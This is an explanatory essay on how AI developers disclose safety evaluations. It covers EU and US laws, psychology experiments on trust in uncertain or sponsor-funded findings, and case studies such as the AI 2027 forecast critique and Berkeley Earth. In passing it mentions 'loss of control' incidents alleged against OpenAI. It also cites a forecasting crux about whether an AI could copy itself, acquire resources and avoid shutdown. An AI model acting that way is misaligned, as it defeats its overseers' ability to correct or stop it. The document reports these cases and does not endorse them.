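The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document more than they must publish. Suppliers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents ready for the EU's AI Office and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carries "systemic risk". Its maker must test it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to officials, but the Act doesn't require the company to publish the test results.

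The European Commission can check AI companies' claims by demanding access to a model and evaluating it, or by appointing independent experts to do so. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign send the AI Office a report on each model that carries systemic risk. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe. The public gets only a summary of the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed.

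California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places the most duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. With each new model they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by stating that they used none.

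SB 53 lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A company could still describe its redactions vaguely, but the text it keeps would be evidence if it misused the rule.

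The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the public will get a yearly summary, but it will leave out company names, so readers can't use it to check a particular developer.

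New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires yearly audits from 2028. Their value will depend on the standard the auditor applies. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan, a company with a weak plan could pass easily. California's registry of AI auditors should make auditors easier to identify, but it doesn't guarantee that they are competent or independent.

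The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers the most of the industry but is the least binding measure, because it is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its November agreements towards the accord, although Altman had already promised them more than two weeks before the signing.

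A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace such promises with checks by licensed organisations on whether a company's safety plan keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield support the bill and expect it to create a market for verification. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for this model. A market could attract the experts that auditing lacks, but if companies choose and pay their own verifiers, it would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

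Courts can obtain evidence that disclosure laws leave private. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. That count comes from a party trying to win its case, and OpenAI can contest it. If the case goes ahead, both sides will have to support their claims with documents and sworn testimony.

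## Experiments on whether open methods persuade distrustful readers

Audits, disclosure laws and sworn testimony can give readers better reasons to believe a figure, but some still won't believe it. Psychologists study this by showing people the same finding with or without a sign of openness, such as shared data or a margin of error, and comparing their reactions.

### Four kinds of effect

Suppose a developer reports that its model gave useful answers to 5% of dangerous requests, and publishes the test data. A reader who distrusts the developer might accept that the 5% figure is accurate, which is trust in the figure. She might think better of the developer, which is trust in the publisher. She might change her mind about whether the model is safe, which is belief in the claim. She might also act differently, perhaps by dropping her support for a ban.

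Any of these can change without the others. The reader could accept the 5% figure and decide that the model is more dangerous than she had thought. She could also accept it but still suspect that the developer hid tests with worse results. An experiment that measures only "trust" would miss both reactions.

Researchers often express the difference between two groups as *d*, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If *d* is 0.2, a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group about 56% of the time. If *d* is 0.8, that happens about 71% of the time, and if there is no difference, 50%. Most of the effects below are closer to 0.2 than to 0.8.

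### Open data, badges and preregistration

*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) summarises three 2022 studies of how open methods affect trust. In three experiments by Song and colleagues, academics and the general public both rated research as more reliable when the researchers had followed open practices. Schneider and colleagues found that badges marking a study as open raised trust among students and academics but had weaker effects on the general public. In Germany, Rosman and colleagues found that sharing materials, data and code raised the public's trust in science, though less consistently in follow-up work.

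Rosman and colleagues also tested whether open practices offset the damage that private funding can do to trust, and found no evidence that they did. Of the three sets of results, this one matters most for AI developers, because their critics already object to the commercial motive. The result isn't conclusive, because detecting a partial offset requires a large sample, and each of these German samples had only about 500 or 600 people.

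Wiechert and colleagues then tested individual practices. They asked people to imagine serving on a jury and gave them short criminal cases. In one case, a 16-year-old implicates his parent in drug dealing, and the defence lawyer cites research showing that suggestive questioning distorts memory. The researchers varied whether they described that research as having about 10 participants or about 1,000, and whether they called it preregistered, meaning that the scientists had filed their plan in advance, or didn't mention preregistration. The mock jurors rated their confidence in the research and the suspect's guilt, both out of 100.

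| Description of the research | Average confidence, people with doctorates | Average confidence, other people |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 participants | 43 | 53 |
| About 1,000 participants | 70 | 68 |
| Preregistration not mentioned | 55 | 60 |
| Preregistered | 58 | 60 |

Sample size made a large difference to the ratings of people both with and without doctorates. Preregistration made no difference among people without doctorates, and the three-point gap among people with doctorates was too small to show whether it had an effect. In a second pair of studies, people with doctorates rated an original study 57, a replication 62 and a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) 64. Other participants did not rate replications or meta-analyses higher than original studies.

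The participants had to read a glossary and pass a test on it before continuing, so they weren't simply ignorant of the terms. But the glossary came at the start, mixed with unrelated terms, whereas in two of Song's three experiments the explanation came immediately before the research. Song's team also combined preregistration with open data and materials, so its result can't show that preregistration works alone. A publisher that fixes its analysis choices in advance would do well to explain, next to the figure, that this stopped it from picking the most flattering result afterwards.

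Readers who are indifferent to preregistration aren't necessarily mistaken. A vague plan doesn't constrain researchers, and Wiechert and colleagues cite a comparison of psychology studies which found that preregistered ones don't necessarily replicate better than others.

None of the descriptions changed the participants' judgements of guilt. Ratings averaged between 45 and 50 in all four studies, and people who had more confidence in the research weren't noticeably less likely to think the suspect guilty. They may have had good reason, since research on how memory works in general can't establish whether this teenager's memory is wrong. Every case included research that favoured the suspect, so the studies can't show whether including it affected the ratings.

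Earlier work on courts found the same gap between judging evidence and acting on it. In one study, training made jurors better at telling good forensic testimony from bad but did not change their verdicts. The 2026 experiments had only 89 to 91 people each, and a contrast between 10 and 1,000 participants is more extreme than most readers will ever see. The experiments are good evidence that people notice sample size, but weaker evidence that nothing else about a study's methods affects their decisions.

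### Error bars and vague caveats

Many publishers fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In one, some participants read that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

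Pooling the four experiments gave these effects, measured as *d* against a text that mentioned no uncertainty:

| How the text stated the uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence without numbers | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in both more. Readers who saw the range were right to trust the number slightly less, because it was less certain than they might have assumed.

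In a further experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the headline figure of 3.9% made no significant difference to their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. These readers were not especially sceptical, since they rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range may have lowered trust in the number slightly, but it did not affect trust in the source. A second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, found the same minimal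 effect for forecasts of future deaths. This is useful to publishers of risk estimates because readers might have reacted differently to uncertainty about the future than about the present.

Readers seem to notice whether a range is given more than how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, it hardly changed how uncertain people thought the figure was. If that holds for AI, METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol might seem about as uncertain to readers as an interval of 11 to 12 hours. So the publisher should state what the width means, for example that the result can't distinguish a model that can do a morning's work from one that can do a week's.

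Open disagreement between experts is harder to present without losing trust. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment on a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. A source had less credibility when half the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when they all agreed that the matter was uncertain. But the review cites another study in which trust in the medical profession rose when outside researchers, rather than the scientists who had done the work, pointed out the uncertainty. Publishing a reviewer's dissent could therefore raise or lower trust.

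### Balanced messages

In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) rewrote persuasive official texts to follow five rules: inform rather than persuade, give both benefits and risks, state the uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

The first experiment used a British health service text that encouraged people to get vaccinated against Covid. The balanced version gave the size of a typical trial, how many people fell ill and how often side effects occurred, and said that nobody knew how long immunity would last. Among the 1,959 people who read one of these two versions, the two groups had about the same average trust in the information and its producers, and about the same average intention to get vaccinated.

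The average did not show how readers differed. People who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text and its producers more than the persuasive text and its producers. They also reported feeling less angry and mentally arguing less with the balanced text. The most enthusiastic readers, about 14% of the sample, trusted the persuasive version slightly more.

The second experiment presented 1,034 people with the case for a new British nuclear power station. Opinion on nuclear power was more evenly divided, and this time the balanced text led to more trust on average, both in the information (*d* = 0.17) and in its producers (*d* = 0.20). The gains again came from people with neutral or negative views.

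Readers of the persuasive nuclear text were more likely than readers of the balanced one to support building the station, even though they trusted what they had read less. Kerr and colleagues didn't ask about support beforehand, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text increased support or the balanced text reduced it. The balanced text included reasons to oppose the station, which some readers may have found convincing. Lower support is not a failure if the aim is to inform readers, though a publisher that counts success as agreement would be tempted by this result to cut the caveats.

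The experiments tested all five rules together, so the results don't show which of them helped. Both persuasive texts argued in favour of something, and a balanced warning might work differently from a balanced endorsement.

### Does the effect depend on what readers already believe?

In an experiment on migration by van der Bles and colleagues, people who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less than other people did, but a margin of error affected both groups in the same way.

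In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) suspected that the earlier texts had not been controversial enough. A figure for net migration doesn't contradict people who oppose immigration. Dries and colleagues therefore wrote statements that would contradict some readers and please others. They told 601 Americans either that Covid vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, or that they were not. They told another 1,001 either that hurricanes had become more frequent in the United States since 1900 or that they had not. Half the statements came with a verbal caveat and a reason for it, such as missing data.

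Without a caveat, people trusted a statement and its source much more when it matched what they already believed. The caveat weakened this effect by raising trust among people whose beliefs the evidence contradicted and lowering it among people whose beliefs the evidence supported. In the hurricane experiment, each standard deviation increase in agreement between the evidence and a reader's beliefs was associated with 0.50 standard deviations more trust in the information when there was no caveat, but only about 0.10 when there was one. The pattern held whether the statement reported more hurricanes or no increase, so it was not limited to climate sceptics. In the vaccine experiment, the pattern appeared clearly only when the statement denied a link.

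In the hurricane experiment, the caveat increased trust among people whose views the evidence contradicted, but they also reported that it made the statement more consistent with what they believed. A hedged statement claims less, so a sceptic has less to object to. Their greater trust may partly reflect relief that the statement left room for their opinion, so the experiment does not establish that admitting uncertainty wins sceptics over.

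The results on belief support that reading. Caveats had little overall effect on what people believed afterwards. Where they had an effect, they moved belief towards the doubt they raised, even among people who trusted the hedged statement less. For example, people who thought vaccines were safe trusted "no link" less when it came with a caveat, but they also became more inclined to think there was a link. Dries and colleagues warn that some participants may have mistaken the question about belief for a test of their attention.

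Both experiments attributed the statements to an unnamed scientific institute so that opinions about a real one wouldn't affect the answers. The sceptics therefore doubted the claim but had no particular reason to doubt the publisher. Someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates danger to sell its products might read a caveat from Anthropic as honest, or as a legal precaution.

### When the figure later turns out to be wrong

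All these experiments measured reactions within minutes, but publishers also have to consider what happens when they revise a figure. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government announcement about a new Covid vaccine. One group heard that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Both groups then learned that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

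The two groups trusted the government's representative equally after the announcement. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34). Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further, though the remaining difference in intention between the groups was small and could have been due to chance.

This is one of the more relevant results for AI because the participants were already sceptical, rating their trust in the government's handling of the pandemic at 2.1 out of 5. Admitting uncertainty helped even though the revised figure fell outside the range given in the cautious announcement. That announcement contained other hedges, such as "hopefully", so the numerical range may not explain the whole effect.

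AI figures change often. For example, Epoch AI made corrections to FrontierMath, and METR fixed its time horizon estimates in March. Readers who saw the earlier numbers without a margin of error had more reason to feel misled.

### Who paid for the study

The best-known experiment on how readers judge a publisher with a stake in the results comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues showed 269 American internal medicine specialists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers varied the quality of each trial (low, medium or high) and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or gave no funding source.

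The effects below are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio below 1 means that a disclosure made the event less likely. Compared with no disclosure, disclosing company funding gave odds ratios of 0.63 for rating the trial as rigorous, 0.71 for confidence in the results and 0.68 for willingness to prescribe the drug. If half the physicians would have been willing to prescribe the drug without a disclosure, an odds ratio of 0.68 would lower that share to about 40%. Compared with disclosing NIH funding, the odds ratio for willingness to prescribe was 0.52, which would lower a share of half to about a third.

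The physicians could recognise good research, and a high-quality trial tripled the odds that they would prescribe, compared with a medium-quality one. Company funding lowered the odds by about the same factor at every level of quality, so running a better trial did not reduce the effect of funding. But moving from a medium-quality to a high-quality trial raised the odds by more than company funding lowered them.

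Only 269 of the 503 physicians approached took part in the experiment. The version with company funding also gave the lead author a financial tie to the company, as NEJM Clinician's summary notes, so the discount may reflect distrust of the author as well as the company. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) adds that participants knew the trials were invented and that the study concerned funding disclosure. Some may have given the answers they thought a careful doctor should give.

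Other studies have had different results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that such disclosures greatly affected their confidence. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* cites one earlier study in which disclosure didn't affect doctors' stated willingness to prescribe, several in which it led them to discount the findings, and others in which a doctor's own disclosure made patients trust that doctor more. The 2012 experiment is good evidence that readers can heavily discount research because of its sponsor, but it doesn't show how much they will do so in other settings.

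### Bias or good sense

Their result worried Kesselheim and colleagues. They thought a trial's rigour should be a primary determinant of its credibility, and its funding disclosure should not (Darrow, *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*, 2012). Industry pays for much medical research, and Kesselheim warned that blanket distrust could keep good findings from reaching patients (Medical Xpress, *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?*, 2012). Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, agreed in an editorial that doctors should judge trials by the quality of the information in the full report.

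*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* replies that a report can't contain everything a reader needs to judge it. The company may have run other trials without publishing them, replaced the planned measure of success with a more flattering one, or compared its drug with a weak rival. Even a large, randomised, blinded trial can mislead in all these ways.

A simple calculation shows why the discount might be the same for good and bad trials. Suppose a reader thinks a drug has an even chance of working, and a trial detects a working drug 80% of the time. A rigorous trial wrongly reports success for a useless drug 5% of the time, and a weaker trial does so 20% of the time. Now suppose the reader suspects that the company ran three trials and would publish only a success. With a useless drug and rigorous trials, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With a working drug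 it is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. (All the figures are fictitious.)

| Published success from | Chance that the drug works, if this was the only trial | Chance that it works, if the company ran three and hid the failures |
|---|---|---|
| A rigorous trial | 94% | 87% |
| A weaker trial | 80% | 67% |

In terms of odds, the suspicion divides the strength of the evidence by 2.3 for the rigorous trial and by 2.0 for the weaker one. A perfectly rational reader would therefore discount both trials by a similar amount, much as the physicians did, so their equal discount at every level of quality doesn't show that they ignored quality.

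How large the discount should have been depends on how often companies hide results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* cites studies in which industry-funded trials reached positive conclusions more often than other trials, and internal documents disclosed in court that revealed selective reporting. The Incidental Economist accepts that the discount is rational if such problems are more common in industry research, but objects that a list of scandals can't show how much more common they are. Companies might also reach more positive conclusions partly because they test more promising drugs. Government-funded researchers have careers to protect too, so a reader who examines only industry's motives may trust government-funded research too much.

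The calculation also shows that a public register listing every trial before it began would remove the suspicion, whereas releasing the raw data from the successful trial wouldn't, because the reader is worried about the other two. In American surveys, 68% said that open data and methods matter, yet 70% expected findings against an organisation's interest to go unpublished, which suggests that the public sees this problem too. An AI developer could do the equivalent of registering trials by lodging a list of planned evaluations with an outside body before testing, then providing a result or an explanation for every entry.

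### The philosophical case against transparency

Some philosophers doubt that openness is a good way to build trust, even when the publisher is honest. Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), notes that most people can't assess scientific evidence themselves, so they accept a finding if science appears to work as they think it should. But many people wrongly believe that good scientists never argue about what to include or use their judgement to clean up data. If openness shows them scientists doing these ordinary things, they may reject a sound finding. John's example is the 2009 leak of climate scientists' emails.

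A reader who believes that a proper benchmark contains no errors could react the same way to Epoch's correction notice and take it as proof that the benchmark was worthless, even though the notice is a sign that somebody checked the problems.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) builds on a criticism by Onora O'Neill to make a different argument, about what openness does to experts. Experts' reasons often depend on training that the public lacks. If they must justify everything in terms the public can follow, they may deceive the public by inventing simpler reasons, or they may do only what they can justify simply and stop using the skill that made them worth consulting. For example, a safety researcher who has read thousands of a model's transcripts may sense that something is wrong long before any test score confirms it. If her team is under pressure to publish only what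 outsiders can check, it might report the score and leave out her warning.

The experiments provide some evidence against the broadest version of John's worry. Showing people a margin of error did little or no harm to their trust in the source, and balanced texts gained trust among doubters. But these texts were short and tidy, so they didn't test the kind of mess that concerns John. Wiechert and colleagues cite one study in which learning about questionable research practices reduced people's trust in psychology, and another in which describing the field's reforms didn't repair the trust lost after failed replications. Both results fit John's prediction. However, losing some trust is the correct response when the practices really are questionable, so these studies can't show that openness destroys trust that people were right to have.

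Hiding messy details is also risky, because if they come out later, readers learn both that the process was messy and that someone hid it. Batteux and colleagues studied false precision rather than hidden methods, but their result suggests that people punish a publisher more for a problem it didn't warn them about. A publisher could also correct the false impression directly by explaining, for example, that large benchmarks usually contain some errors and that it keeps a public list of corrections.

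Another reply is that John's argument works best for experts who deserve trust. He is defending climate science, where many independent groups have examined the evidence. When an AI developer makes claims about its own unreleased model, the sceptic disputes whether the developer deserves trust. Asking her to accept less openness because she might misunderstand what is disclosed would confirm her suspicion.

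Nguyen concedes that openness roots out corruption and bias, but he sees no neat way to get that benefit without damaging expertise. The best compromise depends on which danger is greater. Commercial pressure makes selective reporting a serious risk at AI companies, so they need more scrutiny than a group of experts with nothing to gain. Part of Nguyen's worry is that the public can't follow experts' reasons. An auditor with the right training can, and the researcher could show her the transcripts that caused the alarm. As with any attestation, this helps only if readers trust the auditor.

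### How far the results apply to AI developers

None of the experiments described here used a report from an AI developer. The finding that giving a numerical range does little to reduce trust in the source is the most likely to apply to such reports, because it held across several subjects, a dozen countries, and both present figures and forecasts. It is still worth testing on a report with a company's name on it.

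The findings on sponsors are harder to apply to AI developers. Physicians knew that drug companies benefit from favourable results, so they took "company-funded" to mean "probably too favourable". Some readers suspect AI developers of exaggerating risks, while others suspect them of understating risks. Naming the developer could therefore push distrustful readers in opposite directions, and an experiment that averaged their answers might show no effect. Researchers would have to ask participants beforehand which way they thought the company was biased, then show some of them an alarming result and others a reassuring one.

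Participants in these experiments read between a few sentences and about 540 words, whereas a model report can run to hundreds of pages. Few members of the public will read one, so most will learn that it is open only from a label, much like Schneider's badges, which had weaker effects on the public than on academics. The experiments showed readers a description of open research or a short statement of its limits. They did not test how readers respond when a critic they already trust reanalyses the data and reports the results.

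## What happened when critics were given the data and code

In several disputes, critics or outside researchers were able to rework the evidence. Two are about AI forecasts, and the others are about temperature records, a Covid model and air pollution research. These cases show what openness changed and for whom, but not how often it works, because they are not a random sample.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The group also released a forecasting model and about 300 lines of code. The model estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, only much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolated METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, until it reached a length the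 forecasters thought sufficient for a superhuman coder.

Two months later a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the code and objected above all to the shape of one curve. The forecasters had given it a weight of roughly 40–45%. In this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then all the later ones together, however many there are, fit into a fixed period:

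$$4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

To show how little the past data could settle, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Each curve had three adjustable parameters, and both fit the data about equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months.

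AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defended the curve. METR measures an AI's time horizon by how long tasks take people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. A horizon can only become infinite in a finite time if it grows faster than exponentially. The group concluded that it should have given the accelerating curve more weight. This is a reasonable argument that growth speeds up eventually, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right amount. The group accepted that many curves fit the data.

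Other findings were harder to dispute. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters thought that AI tools had sped up part of the work by only 3% to 30%. This was largely due to a bug. The more complex version of the model was supposed to use a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the code never used it, and the forecasters had entered their own dates instead. A graph that the group had shown to the public didn't come from the model. But titotal also made a mistake, claiming that the group had left its own dates out of the write-up, and apologised after finding them in a table.

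The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the bug titotal exposed moved the median date by about nine months. All the corrections from both critics, plus a few of the group's own, moved the simpler version's median from August 2027 to November 2029 under the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its authors. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

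Both sides could claim support from those numbers. A delay of more than two years is very large for a forecast whose original date was less than three years away, but 30% is still a serious possibility, which was the group's main claim. Lifland first replied that the critique wouldn't significantly move his overall forecast, then added a note that it plausibly would. He explains in AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that his own median had been 2030 when the model's was December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes that nobody had found. Readers who saw only the model's output would not have known how much he discounted it.

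Commentators tended to praise the critics' checking without changing their own overall views. *The practical value of flawed models* calls the investigation phenomenal but finds its philosophical conclusions overconfident. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi is grateful for the critique's substance but objects to the word "bad" in its title.

### Grading the forecast

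Predictions can also be checked against later events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 story. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with the predicted 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

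METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the actual model in which the superhuman coder arrives on the story's schedule, so the model was almost exactly right on this measure. But the time horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace in the misleading graph that the group had shown to the public. A reader who relied on that graph would have wrongly concluded that progress was a third slower than the model predicted.

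The 65% also depends on how the group averaged its predictions. It averaged them within each category and then across categories, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group disclosed all three figures and put the least flattering one in the headline.

By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90% and used 75% for its projections. Some of that increase may have come from dropping older predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which AI had fallen well behind the story. To show how much, the group would also need to report the August result for the February list of predictions.

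In November the group moved its dates again, saying in the subtitle of its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of AI improving AI, will probably come in 2027 after all. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes the update as a reaction to METR's report on the pace of development at Anthropic. He thinks fully automated AI research in 2027 is less likely than not, and asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what the companies had been saying. They may trust METR more than the companies.

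### A structured exchange between worried people and sceptics

In the AI 2027 dispute, the critics became involved after publication. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried a different order, in which people who disagreed about AI risk chose the questions together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

Twenty-two people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, took part in an eight-week project in 2023 to forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. They read background material, wrote out their reasons and debated one another online.

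| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The worried group's risk estimate began 250 times higher than the sceptics' and finished about 170 times higher. Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that laziness or misunderstanding explained the gap, since participants had put in dozens of hours and engaged with the opposing arguments.

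The participants also looked for "cruxes", which here meant questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030 and about broader assumptions, such as how readily society adapts to a new danger, rather than about the next few years. They were much closer when asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon and in what form the harm would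 come, which readers couldn't tell from a headline comparing 20% with 0.12%.

The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how ordinary readers would respond. The worried participants were all specialists in the subject, while most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters, so professional background may explain some of the difference between the groups. But the project is fairly strong evidence that a good process and a shared list of questions aren't enough to get people with firm views to agree within two months.

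### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had criticised some well-known climate research and took sceptics' objections to the global temperature record seriously. Sceptics suspected that growing cities had warmed the weather stations, that many stations were badly placed, and that scientists had chosen and adjusted the data to produce a trend. In 2010 he helped to set up Berkeley Earth to rebuild the land record from scratch. Part of the money came from a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch, whose foundations had also funded opponents of climate policy.

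Berkeley Earth combined records from about 39,000 stations, several times as many as earlier groups had used. A station's readings can jump when it moves or changes its instruments. Earlier groups corrected these jumps by adjusting the numbers, and sceptics distrusted those adjustments. Berkeley Earth instead split the record at each jump, treated the two parts as separate stations, and estimated the average temperature from all the pieces. It put its data and code online.

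In October 2011 the team reported that the land had warmed by about 1°C since the mid-1950s, closely matching the existing records. It tested the objections separately. Very rural stations showed no less warming than the full set, so the growth of cities could not explain the trend. The sceptical blogger Anthony Watts and his volunteers had rated how well American stations were placed, and the badly placed ones showed about the same warming as the better ones.

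That March, Watts had written that he would accept Berkeley Earth's result "even if it proves my premise wrong". In October he didn't accept it, objecting that the team had publicised its papers before peer review and had applied his ratings to 60 years of data when they could support only about 30.

The second objection was reasonable, because volunteers who photographed a station in 2008 couldn't tell where it had stood in 1955. But it wasn't enough to support Watts's general case. A 2011 paper he co-wrote had found that poor siting affected daily highs and lows in opposite directions, leaving the trend in average US temperature almost unchanged. In July 2012 he released a draft paper that again argued for a large effect.

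Muller did change his mind. In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, published in the *New York Times* in 2012, he wrote that global warming was real and that humans were almost entirely the cause. His views had changed less than the title suggests, because he had already written in 2003 that carbon dioxide would probably prove to be the greatest pollutant in human history. His claim about human causes also went beyond the temperature record, and Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked on the 2011 papers, declined to put her name to the analysis of causes. A sceptic could therefore accept the temperature readings and still dispute Muller's conclusion about the cause of the warming.

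Some of the people who had demanded open data came to support the project. Steven Mosher, who had co-written a critical book about the leaked climate emails, joined Berkeley Earth and became an author of its papers. Many mainstream climate scientists showed little interest, since the result matched what they already thought.

### The Imperial College epidemic model

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published a projection that Covid could kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop it. The figure came from a simulation Ferguson had written years earlier for influenza, which he described as thousands of lines of undocumented code. Outside programmers, including some from Microsoft, helped tidy it up, and Imperial released the new version in late April.

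On 6 May a software engineer using the name Sue Denim reviewed the simulation's code on the website Lockdown Sceptics. The simulation uses random numbers to decide who infects whom, so two runs normally differ. Runs with the same starting seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers, should give the same answer, but researchers in Edinburgh had found that they sometimes didn't. Denim also complained that the code lacked proper tests, and concluded that every paper based on it should be retracted. The *Daily Telegraph* later quoted experts who called the code a "buggy mess". Ferguson's standing had already suffered because he had broken lockdown rules and resigned as a government adviser the day before Denim's review.

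The fault was real, but it arose only when the program saved and reloaded the simulated population in a particular way, and the developers fixed it. Imperial's defenders replied that researchers average many random runs, so small differences between single runs wouldn't change the conclusions. That defence is sound only if the fault adds random noise rather than pushing all the results in one direction, and somebody had to rerun the whole analysis to check this.

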